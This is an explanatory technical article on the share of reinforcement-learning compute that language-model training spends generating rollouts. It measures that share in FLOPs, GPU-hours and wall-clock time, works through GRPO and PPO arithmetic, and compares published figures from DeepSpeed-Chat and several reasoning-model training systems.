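# How much of reinforcement-learning training compute goes to generating rollouts, and how it compares with pretraining

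## What a reinforcement-learning step does, and three ways to measure its cost

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in training a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. During this stage, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. A scoring procedure rates the rollouts, and a training program adjusts the model to make rollouts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

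Developers of reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before an answer, have put fast-growing amounts of compute into reinforcement learning. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that it raised reinforcement-learning compute by another order of magnitude for its o3 model. This compute goes to generating rollouts and updating the model on them, in proportions that depend heavily on the unit of measurement. Rollouts can easily take a quarter of a run's arithmetic but three quarters of its hardware time.

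### Pretraining, and the loop that follows it

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the model to predict each token in a very large body of existing text from the tokens before it. Each stretch of text goes through two passes. The forward pass runs the tokens through the model's weights (its adjustable numbers, also called parameters) and produces a prediction at each position. The backward pass calculates what small change to each weight would improve the predictions, and the program then updates the weights. The hardware can process thousands of positions in parallel because the text already exists.

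Reinforcement learning uses the same two passes, but the model must first generate the text they run on. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating cycle of generation, evaluation and update, in which each update changes the model, so the next one needs fresh rollouts. A gradient update here is the forward and backward pass over scored rollouts that changes the weights. The GPUs (the processors that do the work) that produce rollouts are called the generator, and those that compute gradient updates are called the trainer. Some systems use separate GPUs for each, and others alternate the same GPUs between the two jobs.

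The commonest recipe in openly published work is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, and Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, call it the open-source standard. A step begins with a batch of questions. For each question the current model generates a group of rollouts; in *DeepSeekMath* the group had 64 members, with a maximum length of 1,024 tokens. Then a second model trained to judge answers, or a simple rule such as a comparison with the known solution, gives every rollout a reward *r*. The program works out how well each rollout did relative to its own group:

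$$\text{advantage} = \frac{r - \text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

If one rollout in a group of four is right (reward 1) and three are wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right rollout therefore gets an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a rollout is assigned that rollout's advantage, so the update raises the probability of the tokens in the right rollout and lowers it for those in the other three.

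A clipping rule and a penalty keep the change small. The clipping rule removes the benefit of moving a token's probability more than a set fraction from its value at generation time. The penalty discourages drift from a reference model, which is a frozen earlier copy. The new weights then go to the generator, and the next step begins.

GRPO is derived from an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses an additional model called the critic to predict how well a half-finished rollout will turn out. The critic must also be trained, and it is typically as large as the main model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO drops the critic and uses the group average as its baseline. This avoids training a critic but requires more generation, because the average is unreliable when it covers too few rollouts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*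 (2025) notes that GRPO runs often use far more samples per prompt than PPO runs.

When all the rollouts in a group succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group gives no gradient apart from the drift penalty, although it took as much compute to generate as any other. In *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), the training program collects rollouts with nonzero advantage in a buffer and keeps generating until the buffer holds a full batch, and only then makes an update.

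### Counting the arithmetic

A FLOP is one floating-point operation (an addition or a multiplication), and "FLOPs" here means a count of operations, not a speed. The standard counting rules come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). In a forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* FLOPs per token. The backward pass needs about twice as many. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a code-generation model, explains that this is because the backward pass computes gradients with respect to both the weights and each layer's inputs, and each of these takes about as much work as the forward pass. The two passes together need about 6*N* FLOPs per token.

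In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many blocks of weights, so *N* should count only the parameters each token uses, called the active parameters.

Generating a token takes one forward pass, at 2*N*. Training on a token takes a forward and a backward pass, at 6*N*. Write *G* for the number of tokens generated and *U* for the number of tokens trained on, where a token counts twice if the trainer uses it twice. The rollout share of FLOPs is then

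$$\frac{2NG}{2NG + 6NU} = \frac{G}{G + 3U}$$

Model size cancels out. If the trainer uses every generated token exactly once, *G* equals *U* and generation's share is 25%. The share exceeds 50% only when *G* exceeds 3*U*, meaning fewer than one in three generated tokens is used in an update.

*DeepSeekMath* uses 64 rollouts of 1,024 tokens for each question, a total of 65,536 tokens. For its 7-billion-parameter model, generating them takes about 9.2 × 10^14 FLOPs, and one update on them takes about 2.8 × 10^15.

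### What moves the 25%

Discarded rollouts raise the rollout share of FLOPs because they add to *G* but not to *U*. Chen and colleagues ran several training experiments on open models with programming tasks, and two of them suggest that even very wasteful sampling raises the share only to about half. In the first, with Qwen3-235B, the generator started more rollouts than the trainer needed and dropped the unfinished ones, 60% of the total, as soon as the batch was full. If the dropped rollouts used as many tokens on average as the kept ones, *G* was 2.5 times *U* and the rollout share was about 45%. The dropped rollouts may have used fewer tokens because they were stopped early, or more because they were on course to be unusually long. In the second experiment, with GLM-5, every rollout succeeded on 55% of the problems. Discarding only the rollouts for those problems gives a share of about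 43%, again assuming equal lengths.

Repeated updates on the same rollouts, by contrast, lower the rollout share of compute. GRPO as first published allows any number of updates per batch, though *DeepSeekMath* used only one. The rollout share falls to 14% with two training passes over each token and to 8% with four. Splitting a batch into several smaller updates doesn't change the share, because each token is still used only once.

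Other models may have to read the rollouts too. The drift penalty requires a forward pass of the reference model over every rollout, and a learned reward model requires another. Neither pass generates anything or changes any weights, so both enlarge the total without entering the numerator. Let *a* be the combined size of these extra models relative to the model in training. The share becomes

$$\frac{G}{(1+a)G + 3U}$$

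When *G* equals *U*, adding a reference model of the same size lowers the rollout share of FLOPs from 25% to 20%, and adding an equally large reward model lowers it to 17%. PPO lowers it further because it also uses a critic. According to Besta and colleagues, the critic makes one forward pass when the system assesses the rollouts, then a forward and backward pass in training. If all four models are the same size, each token takes 2*N* FLOPs to generate and 18*N* FLOPs to process afterward, so the rollout share is only 10%. Checking final answers with a rule instead of a reward model requires no model arithmetic.

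Shared prompts also lower generation's share. The generator can read a prompt once for the whole group and store the result, whereas a simple trainer processes the prompt again with each rollout. For 64 rollouts of 1,000 tokens with a common prompt of 1,000 tokens, the generator handles 65,000 tokens and the trainer 128,000, so generation's share is about 14%.

The 2*N* and 6*N* rules count multiplication by the weights but omit attention, the operation that combines each token with those before it, which matters at long contexts. In a model with the standard shape assumed by Kaplan and colleagues, attention increases forward-pass compute by a fraction *n*/(12*d*), where *n* is the context length and *d* is the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside it). They could neglect this term because they worked mostly with contexts of 1,024 tokens. For a width of 4,096,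 attention adds 2% at that length but 67% at 32,768 tokens.

Attention does not by itself raise the rollout share. *CWM* puts attention compute in training at three times that of the forward pass, the same ratio as for the weights, so attention increases the compute for generating a rollout and training on it by the same proportion. This assumes that the trainer skips the half of the attention table in which tokens would combine with later ones. However, attention makes long rollouts take more compute relative to short ones, which can change the share when some rollouts are discarded. If the trainer keeps a rollout of 10,000 tokens and discards one of 30,000, the rollout share is 57% counting weights alone and 63% with attention included, at a width of 4,096. Attention also means that 6*N* per token undercounts the compute for updates, which matters when comparing a long-context reinforcement-learning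 run with pretraining on short texts.

### Why decoding leaves the hardware underused

A model processes text in two ways, which need the same weight arithmetic per token (2*N*) but can take different amounts of time. Prefill handles existing text, such as a prompt, by passing many tokens through the weights at once. Decoding generates new text one token at a time, with a separate pass through the model for each, because each token depends on the one before. The chip therefore fetches the weights from memory once for a whole stretch of text in prefill, but once for every new token in decoding.

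NVIDIA lists its H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, with a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. The first figure assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles the standard rate by exploiting a regular pattern of zeros in the weights (NVIDIA, 2022). Without sparsity, the rate is about 989 trillion. Dividing that rate by the memory bandwidth gives about 295 operations for every byte read from memory, and Baseten's *Calculating Inference Bottlenecks* gives the same figure. A computation that does fewer than 295 operations per byte leaves arithmetic units waiting for data.

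A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and each token requires two operations on it. A chip that decodes a single sequence therefore does one operation per byte, about a three-hundredth of what it could do. Decoding many sequences together lets one reading of the weights serve all of them. With *B* sequences the chip does *B* operations per byte, so roughly 300 sequences must run together before arithmetic becomes the limit. Eight-bit weights do not lower this threshold if the arithmetic is also 8-bit, because the chip's arithmetic rate doubles as the bytes halve. Mixture-of-experts models raise the threshold because each sequence uses only some of the experts. A model with ten times as many total as active parameters needs something like ten times as many sequences to do as many operations per byte.

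This leaves out the attention cache. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token, the generator saves intermediate results for all earlier tokens and reads them back at each step. Adding sequences to a batch spreads each read of the weights over more tokens, but every sequence has its own cache, which takes up memory and must also be read at each step. The attention part of decoding therefore stays at about one operation per byte read, however large the batch becomes, at least in the plain form of attention.

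*All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates this effect for Llama 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips. The threshold for the weights alone is 240 sequences. But with contexts of 8,192 tokens, each sequence's cache takes 6.7 gigabytes, and memory runs out at about 16 sequences. The eight chips together can then generate at most 788 tokens per second, which at 2*N* FLOPs per token is about 1.3% of their peak. Enough memory for 240 sequences would raise this to only 1.6%. Newer designs shrink the cache to one fifth the size by sharing stored values among parts of the attention mechanism, which lets 64 sequences fit and raises the figure to about 6%.

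These percentages measure utilisation, which is the useful arithmetic done divided by what the hardware could have done in the same time. Engineers often call it model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). Gradient updates have much higher utilisation than generation because the rollouts are already written, so the trainer can process all their tokens in parallel. *LLM training*, an engineering reference page, assumes 40% for H100s in training.

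Rollouts of uneven length make generation even less efficient, because the batch shrinks as the shorter ones finish, until only a few sequences are still decoding.

### From a quarter of the FLOPs to three quarters of the GPU time

This example uses the earlier *DeepSeekMath* group of 64 full-length rollouts on one H100, without the reference and reward models. The utilisation figures are round numbers chosen for illustration and don't come from a particular run. At the chip's peak rate, generation would take 0.93 seconds and the update 2.78 seconds, or 25% and 75% of the total. At 3% utilisation in generation and 30% in the update, generation takes 31 seconds and the update a little over 9. Rollouts then take about 77% of GPU time for the same amount of arithmetic, and the chip averages about 9% utilisation over the whole 40 seconds.

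Only the ratio of the two utilisations matters for the split. If *u* is utilisation in updates divided by utilisation in generation, the rollout share of GPU time is

$$\frac{uG}{uG + 3U}$$

If each token is used once, generation takes more than half of GPU time when its utilisation is below a third of the trainer's. Because of how decoding works, utilisation easily falls that low, which largely explains how rollouts can take up most of a run's time while accounting for a minority of its FLOPs.

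The same tenfold gap has different effects on the variants above. The table assumes that all models are the same size, that discarded rollouts are as long as kept ones, and that reference, reward and critic passes reach the trainer's 30%, since they also process existing text.

| Case | Rollout share of FLOPs | Rollout share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Every token used in one update | 25% | 77% |
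| 60% of rollouts discarded | 45% | 89% |
| Two updates on every token | 14% | 63% |
| Four updates on every token | 8% | 45% |
| One update, plus reference model | 20% | 71% |
| One update, plus reference and reward models | 17% | 67% |
| PPO with all four models | 10% | 53% |

Generation takes more than half of GPU time in every row but one, and it never takes half of the FLOPs.

The low average utilisation can also make hardware-based estimates of compute too high. A common method multiplies GPU-hours by the chip's peak rate and an assumed utilisation. For the run in the example, assuming the 40% that suits ordinary training would overstate FLOPs more than fourfold.

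### FLOPs, GPU-hours and wall-clock time

FLOPs measure how much computation went into the model. The count does not depend on the chip, the software or the skill of the engineers, which makes it the right unit for comparing reinforcement learning with pretraining. For the same reason, it is a poor measure of cost, since a FLOP in decoding can occupy a GPU ten times as long as a FLOP in an update.

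GPU-hours measure how much GPU time the run used, and so roughly what it cost. One GPU-hour is one GPU occupied for one hour, whether busy or idle, so the total includes time spent waiting for memory, for a slow rollout or for the other half of the system.

Wall-clock time shows how long the run takes and which part of it an engineer should speed up. In a synchronous step, the update waits until all the rollouts in a batch are finished. Gholipour and colleagues divide such a step into four timed phases: rollout, reward evaluation, update, and the transfer of new weights to the generator. Reward evaluation and weight transfer can take a long time with hardly any model arithmetic. In programming tasks, for example, the reward may depend on running the generated code in a sandbox, an isolated environment. When Chen and colleagues tried 960 rollouts at once, they hit the limits of their account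 with the sandbox provider, and a sandbox took an hour to start.

Adding hardware affects the three measures differently. If twice as many GPUs finish a job in half the time, its FLOPs and GPU-hours stay the same and only the wall-clock time falls. Updates come fairly close to this, but a single rollout does not. Besta and colleagues distinguish a computation's work, its total number of operations, from its depth, the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another. The depth of generation grows with the length of the rollout because each token can be generated only after the previous one, and extra GPUs don't shorten that chain. According to figures in Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, an H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read its full memory once. If every decoding step has to do that, a rollout of 32,000 tokens takes about 13 minutes, no matter how many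 other GPUs are generating other rollouts.

When the same GPUs alternate between generation and updates, the rollout share of GPU-hours equals the rollout share of wall-clock time. This no longer holds in asynchronous training, where generation and updates run at the same time. In Chen and colleagues' Qwen3-235B run, 192 GPUs generated rollouts and 64 trained the model, so generation took 75% of the GPU-hours, compared with the roughly 45% of FLOPs estimated above. Generation's share of wall-clock time has no clear meaning here because both pools ran throughout, although the training GPUs spent 30% of the time waiting for rollouts.

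The trainer in that run reached 10.5% utilisation, far below the 30% in the example. Together with the two shares, this implies that the generator reached only 2% to 3% of its 16-bit peak, depending on whether the trainer's figure includes its waiting time. This estimate is rough and relies on the same assumption about the length of the discarded rollouts, but it suggests that the example's 3% is realistic.

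## DeepSpeed-Chat, 2023: a small share of the arithmetic and a large share of the time

Even before reasoning models, generation took a much larger share of reinforcement learning's training time than of its arithmetic. In 2022 and 2023, developers used reinforcement learning mainly to turn language models into chat assistants, with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chat model then trains to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi et al., 2023) presents Microsoft's open-source framework for this training and treats the computation that generation needs separately from the time it takes. The case is now historical, with answers of only 256 tokens, but the set-up is simple enough to test the counting rules on.

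### The benchmark

DeepSpeed-Chat follows the three steps of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 method for training chat models: fine-tuning on answers written by people, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning with PPO. Yao and colleagues ran it on OPT, a family of openly released language models. The chat model being trained, called the actor, ranged from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, and the reward model had 350 million.

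Reinforcement learning took most of the training time. With a 13-billion-parameter actor on eight A100 GPUs (the generation before the H100), the reinforcement-learning step took 10.8 hours, or 80% of the total, and the two steps before it took 2.75 hours together. With a 66-billion-parameter actor on 64 GPUs, reinforcement learning took 7.5 of about 9 hours.

The reinforcement-learning benchmark makes one pass over 131,900 queries, each 256 tokens long and given one 256-token answer. A step handles at most 1,024 of these query-answer pairs. Yao and colleagues report a total of 135 million tokens, split equally between queries and answers, but 131,900 pairs of 512 tokens come to 67.5 million, half the stated total. This discrepancy doesn't affect how the arithmetic divides between generation and training, but it makes any estimate of the run's total compute uncertain by a factor of two.

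### Reconstructing the 20%

Yao and colleagues put generation at "approximately 20% of the total computation" and training at the other 80%. The formula for the rollout share of FLOPs gives 25% when the trainer uses every token once. Counting the prompts does not change this share, because each prompt has only one answer here. The generator and the trainer therefore both process 512 tokens per prompt-answer pair, with generation using 2*N* FLOPs per token and training using 6*N*.

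The critic explains very little of the gap. PPO systems usually start the critic as a copy of the reward model, which here has about 350 million parameters, compared with the actor's 13 billion. Including the critic's scoring pass, its update and the reward model's pass lowers generation's share of the arithmetic only from 25% to 24%. A critic as large as the actor would lower it much more.

Including the reference model would close the gap. As in the earlier calculation, its forward pass raises the total from 8*N* to 10*N* FLOPs per token and lowers generation's share to 20%. Yao and colleagues describe the training phase as running "the reference actor model" through a couple of forward and backward passes. The wording is loose, since a reference model gets no backward pass, but it suggests they counted the reference model's work under training.

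Activation recomputation would have the same effect. A trainer normally stores intermediate results from the forward pass for the backward pass. To save memory, it can discard them and recompute them just before back-propagation, as in the training schedules that *Reducing Activation Recomputation* (2023) illustrates. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the update from 6*N* to 8*N* per token.

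The table gives the shares for the 13-billion-parameter actor. Its last column counts only decoding and omits the prefill of the prompt, which makes up half of the tokens the generator processes.

| Work counted | Generation's share of FLOPs | Decoding's share of FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Actor's generation and update | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Plus critic and reward model | 24.2% | 12.1% |
| Plus reference model or full recomputation | 19.5% | 9.7% |
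| Plus both | 16.3% | 8.2% |

The third row fits the published figure best. These counts omit attention, which adds less than 1% at 512 tokens. Decoding, the slow part, therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the arithmetic.

### Why a fifth of the arithmetic can take most of the time

According to Yao and colleagues, generation can take a large part of the elapsed time despite its small share of the computation, because the actor must run 256 times to write one answer and memory bandwidth limits the speed of each run. In their timings of a 1.3-billion-parameter actor, generation took most of the time in each step.

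According to *RLHFSpec* (2025), generation takes more than 68.4% of the time in RLHF. If generation took that share of a step's time and 20% of its computation, the figure from DeepSpeed-Chat, the GPUs would do arithmetic nearly nine times as fast in the rest of the step as in generation.

The 20–80 split also determines how much an engineer gains by speeding up either phase. If the GPUs do *g* FLOPs per second in generation and *t* in training, the average over the whole step is

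$$\frac{1}{0.2/g + 0.8/t}$$

Suppose *g* is 10 trillion and *t* is 100 trillion. The average is then 36 trillion, and generation takes 71% of the time. Doubling the training rate raises the average to only 42 trillion, while doubling the generation rate raises it to 56 trillion.

### The hybrid engine

The framework's main remedy was the Hybrid Engine, which uses the same GPUs for generation and training but changes how the model is laid out on them. For training it uses ZeRO, a technique that divides the weights and other data needed for training among the GPUs so that none has to store everything. At each layer, a GPU must then fetch the weights it lacks from the others. This is acceptable when one fetch serves a large batch of complete texts, but during decoding the GPUs would have to repeat it for every new token.

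When a model is too large for one GPU, the engine therefore switches to tensor parallelism for generation. Each GPU keeps a fixed slice of every layer and computes that slice's part of the result, which reduces traffic between GPUs. The engine also uses low-level routines written for inference, manages attention-cache memory separately, and runs the largest batches that fit. When generation ends, it returns the model to its training layout.

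Yao and colleagues found that DeepSpeed-Chat's generation throughput with a 1.3-billion-parameter actor was up to 9 times that of a Hugging Face system and up to 15 times that of Colossal-AI, another training framework. Across several model sizes on one eight-GPU machine, the whole reinforcement-learning step ran 1.4 to 10.5 times as fast as with Hugging Face and 6 to 19 times as fast as with Colossal-AI. They attribute these gains to faster generation. But speeding up one phase never speeds up the whole step by a larger factor, so faster generation cannot fully explain the largest gains unless it improved even more at other model sizes. Some of the gain probably came from the training phase, where DeepSpeed-Chat's memory savings also allowed larger batches.

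Even so, the GPUs did far less arithmetic than they could have. At 10*N* FLOPs per token, the 13-billion-parameter run needed about 8.8 × 10^18 FLOPs if it processed 67.5 million tokens, and twice that if it processed 135 million. Over 10.8 hours on eight A100s, this works out at 28 or 56 trillion FLOPs per second for each GPU, which is 9% or 18% of the chip's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion. Yao and colleagues estimate that the older systems ran at less than 5% of peak.

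Adding GPUs could make generation less efficient again. At first, more GPUs leave more memory for large batches, so throughput can grow faster than the number of GPUs. But each step is limited to 1,024 pairs, which leaves only 16 answers per GPU on 64 GPUs, or 128 for each copy of a model that eight GPUs share. The 30-billion-parameter run took 18 hours on eight 80-gigabyte A100s and 4 hours on 64, so the same amount of training took 256 GPU-hours instead of 144. The 13-billion-parameter run's total rose only from 72 to 80 GPU-hours.

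### Uneven answers

DeepSpeed-Chat's benchmark counts every answer as 256 tokens long. Real answers vary in length, and by 2024 engineers had identified this variation as a major source of inefficiency. *Optimizing RLHF Training for Large Language Models with Stage Fusion* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined a million requests to chat models and the responses. For each model, the 99.9th-percentile response length was more than ten times the median.

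Such outliers are rare, but a large batch is likely to contain one. The chance of at least one answer beyond the 99.9th percentile is 63% among 1,000 answers and 95% among 3,000. Suppose 999 answers have 300 tokens each and one has 3,000. The long answer accounts for about 1% of the tokens and about 1% of the decoding arithmetic on the weights, but 2,700 of the 3,000 consecutive decoding steps produce tokens for that answer alone. Those steps are barely faster than the earlier ones because, as Zhong and colleagues explain, the time per step stays almost constant until the batch is large enough to saturate the GPU.

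They found the same pattern while training a proprietary model with hundreds of billions of parameters. More than half of generation time went to the longest 10% of answers. Raising the maximum length affected fewer than 1% of the answers but made each training iteration take substantially longer.

RLHFuse uses the time spent waiting for the longest answers. Once the number of unfinished answers falls below a threshold, it moves them and their attention caches to a few GPUs. The other GPUs start running the reference, reward and critic models on the finished answers. In tests with answers of up to 1,024 tokens, moving about the last 20% of the batch worked best. The longest answer still takes as long as before, and the update still has to wait for it because the trainer draws its mini-batches at random from the whole set.

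RLHFuse also addresses idle time in the update. Very large models are often split into a chain of stages on different GPUs, and the batch passes through in pieces. Later stages wait for the first piece to arrive, and earlier stages wait for the last to finish. With *S* stages and *M* pieces, the idle fraction is (*S* − 1)/(*S* − 1 + *M*), which is nearly half when *S* and *M* are equal and large. RLHFuse sends the actor's and the critic's updates through the GPUs in opposite directions, so that each fills gaps left by the other. When the update also has poor utilisation, generation's share of GPU time is smaller than the decoding problem alone would suggest.

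Zhong and colleagues tested RLHFuse on 256 GPUs with actors and critics of 13 billion to 65 billion parameters. Their critics were about 0.4 to 2.5 times the size of the actors, whereas DeepSpeed-Chat's was tiny. By the same counting as above, with the reference and reward models included, generation accounts for only 6% to 14% of the FLOPs. RLHFuse processed 2.5 to 3.7 times as many samples per second as DeepSpeed-Chat. Overlapping the stages raised throughput to only 1.2 to 1.4 times that of the same system without overlap, so most of the speedup came from better ways of dividing the models among GPUs and from other engineering.

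### From hundreds of tokens to tens of thousands

Preference-based training was already making answers longer. In the experiments in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), average answer length rose sharply after PPO in every setting. Reasoning models and software agents then produced much longer sequences. NVIDIA's *Performance Summary* for its reinforcement-learning software includes a software-engineering run with a limit of 131,072 tokens per sequence and an average of 31,599. That average is about 62 times the 512 tokens of a DeepSpeed-Chat query and answer.

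Longer answers increase decoding's share of generation. In DeepSpeed-Chat, half of the generator's arithmetic was prefill of the prompt, which is fast. When a model answers a short question with tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of the arithmetic is decoding, and the growing attention caches leave memory for fewer answers at a time. Software agents fall in between because part of their sequence is tool output, which the model reads rather than writes.

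Generation time also grows with answer length because the steps run one after another. At the 24 milliseconds per step estimated earlier for an H100 reading its full memory, a 256-token answer takes about 6 seconds, and the longest permitted sequence of 131,072 tokens would take 52 minutes. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports that mainstream RLHF frameworks still run generation, scoring and updates synchronously on one shared pool of GPUs, so the slowest answer still delays scoring and updates.

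## Synchronous training on long reasoning: rollouts at half to nine-tenths of step time

Generating long chains of reasoning can take more than nine-tenths of the time in a synchronous training step. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for 32-billion-parameter models trained with veRL, a widely used open-source framework. With a limit of 16,000 tokens per rollout, generation took 91% of wall-clock time for a mathematics model and 84% for a code model. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95%.

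The runs used GRPO, and the timings cover three stages: rollout, reward and training. The training stage can include a reference pass as well as the update.

He and colleagues, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ByteDance, also traced a mathematics training run on 64 GPUs of unspecified type. The average rollout grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps. In one step where they monitored every GPU, the worst case was the first GPU to finish, which sat idle for about 76% of the rollout phase. They report that over 46% of GPU resources sit idle in veRL and similar systems. If this figure also holds for the mathematics run, its GPUs were idle for about half of the rollout phase on average.

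### How a few long rollouts hold up a batch

Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollPacker*, describe a run small enough to follow in detail. A 14-billion-parameter model makes eight attempts at each of 128 questions, so a step has 1,024 rollouts. The hardware is 32 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. If each pair of GPUs holds one copy of the model, as on the server they monitored, 16 copies generate 64 rollouts each. The limit is 16,000 tokens, but three quarters of the rollouts end within about 1,100. The step then goes like this:

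1. Each copy decodes its 64 rollouts together, adding one token to each of them at every decoding step.
2. After about 1,100 decoding steps, the average copy has only 16 rollouts left, but each decoding step still takes almost as long as before.
3. When a copy's last rollout ends, its GPUs go idle. They can't start on the next batch until the model has been updated.
4. One copy has a rollout that runs to the limit, and it continues for all 16,000 decoding steps.
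5. Only then do all 32 GPUs move on to the update.

Suppose 15 of the copies finish after 4,000 decoding steps and the last one after 16,000, and every step takes equally long. The 15 copies are then idle for 75% of the phase, so 70% of all GPU time in the phase is spent waiting.

All of this counts as rollout time. The phase lasts from the start of the first rollout to the end of the last, and its GPU-hours include the time GPUs spend idle.

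Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIDE* that although the weights must stay fixed until the last rollout ends, idle GPUs could meanwhile compute gradients on finished rollouts. They measured how much conventional synchronous training loses on two tasks and several kinds of GPU. Idle time accounted for 13% to 30% of each step's GPU-hours. Decoding in shrinking batches wasted another 2.5% to 10%, compared with having a single GPU generate all of a step's rollouts to keep the batch as large as possible.

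One of their runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with eight H200s, a later GPU with more memory than the H100. Their figures imply that rollouts took about 67% of GPU-hours, including 15 percentage points of idle time and 8 points lost to small batches. Without these losses from stragglers, ordinary decoding would still have taken about 56% of the remaining GPU-hours.

Memory shortages can delay the stragglers further. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) studied production workloads at Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. The attention cache of one long rollout can grow from a few hundred megabytes to tens of gigabytes. When memory runs out, the generator evicts some unfinished rollouts and later has to prefill their text again. This takes more time and more FLOPs, and the formula for the rollout share of FLOPs omits the extra FLOPs. In a run with the vision-language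 model Qwen2-VL-72B, evictions were frequent early in the rollout phase, and the last few groups of long rollouts took up nearly half of rollout time.

### Measurements from other runs

*SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rollouts take up to 70% of training time at lengths such as 16,000 tokens. The paper doesn't make clear which run this figure comes from, and its graph of the time breakdown is for an 8-billion-parameter model with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Elsewhere it gives the same 70% as a share of "computational resources". The figure makes sense as a share of time or GPU-hours, but nothing suggests that it comes from counting FLOPs.

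*SRT* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that rollouts took an average of 65% of step time across four training algorithms. The paper's table of timings supports this figure rather than the "over 70%" given in its introduction: 66% for PPO, 74% for GRPO, 54% for DAPO (a variant of GRPO) and 66% for ReTool, in which the model uses tools over several turns.

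The lowest shares for a large model come from Gholipour and colleagues, who measured them for their September 2026 survey. They trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on 16 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and averaged the timings over the first 60 steps. They took prompt and answer lengths from a week of requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud service rather than from reasoning problems. Rollouts took 49% of step time. When they kept the prompts but lengthened the answers to imitate extended reasoning, the share rose to 58%. They describe the test as a small-scale illustration, not a benchmark.

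Three more studies give figures within this range. Yang, Li and Wen (2026), in *CTRL*, timed synchronous runs on four-GPU machines. *ROSE* (2026) covers models that act in simulated environments over many turns. Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, trained a small model on four A40s, an older type of GPU.

| Source and run | Model size (parameters) | Length limit (tokens) | What counts as a step | Rollout share of wall-clock time |
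|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, mathematics | 32 billion | 16,000 | Rollout, reward, training | 91% |
| He and colleagues, code | 32 billion | 16,000 | Rollout, reward, training | 84% |
| Qin and colleagues, Kimi-K2 | about 1 trillion | 98,304 | Rollout, training, weight update | 87% |
| Qin and colleagues, Moonlight | 16 billion | 65,536 | Rollout, training, weight update | 84% |
| Qin and colleagues, Qwen2-VL | 72 billion | 40,960 | Rollout, training, weight update | 63% |
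| Gao and colleagues, three tasks | 14 billion | 16,000 | Rollout, reward, training | 66–72% |
| *ROSE*, two tasks | 8 and 32 billion | 32,000 | Rollout, training, weight transfer | over 70% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 billion (graph) | 16,000 (text), 4,000 (graph) | Rollout, scoring by other models, update | up to 70% |
| Yang and colleagues, A800 GPUs | 8 billion | 16,000 | Generation, reference pass and update, switching | 70% |
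| Yang and colleagues, H100 GPUs | 14 billion | 16,000 | Generation, reference pass and update, switching | 55% |
| Chang and colleagues, four algorithms | 1.5 billion | not stated | Generation, all other work | 54–74% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | 32 billion | not stated | Rollout, reward, update, weight transfer | 49%, or 58% with longer answers |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1.5 billion | not stated | Generation, all other work | at least 50% |

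### Why the shares differ so much

The length limit explains little of the variation in rollouts' share of step time. He et al. and Gao et al. used the same framework, algorithm and limit, yet found shares of 91% and 72% for mathematics. One likely reason is that their rollouts differed in length. Most rollouts in the 14-billion-parameter run were short, while the average in He et al.'s traced run rose to 10,000 tokens.

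Such long rollouts need large caches, which keep batches small. In Qwen2.5-32B, which He and colleagues used in their later tests, the cache takes about 0.26 megabytes per token, or 2.6 gigabytes for a 10,000-token rollout. Four 80-gigabyte GPUs that share a copy of the model could hold fewer than 100 such rollouts, well short of the roughly 300 needed to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy.

Yet longer rollouts do not always raise generation's share of step time, because they also take longer to train on. Yang and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on A800s, both with 128 rollouts per step. One answered directly, averaging 658 tokens, and the other reasoned first, averaging 9,405. Each step of the second run had twelve times as many tokens, but generation took 70% of the time, compared with 71% in the first.

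Rollout lengths varied far more in the first run. A few rollouts in every thousand reached its limit of 8,000 tokens, more than twelve times the average, and a training step with such a rollout spends most of its decoding steps on a nearly empty batch. In the second run, the limit was less than twice the average and 19% of rollouts reached it, so the batch stayed fuller until the end. Production runs can lie between these two. *RL in the Wild* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of about 8,400 tokens and a maximum of 32,000 for mathematics tasks in the training of a 235-billion-parameter model.

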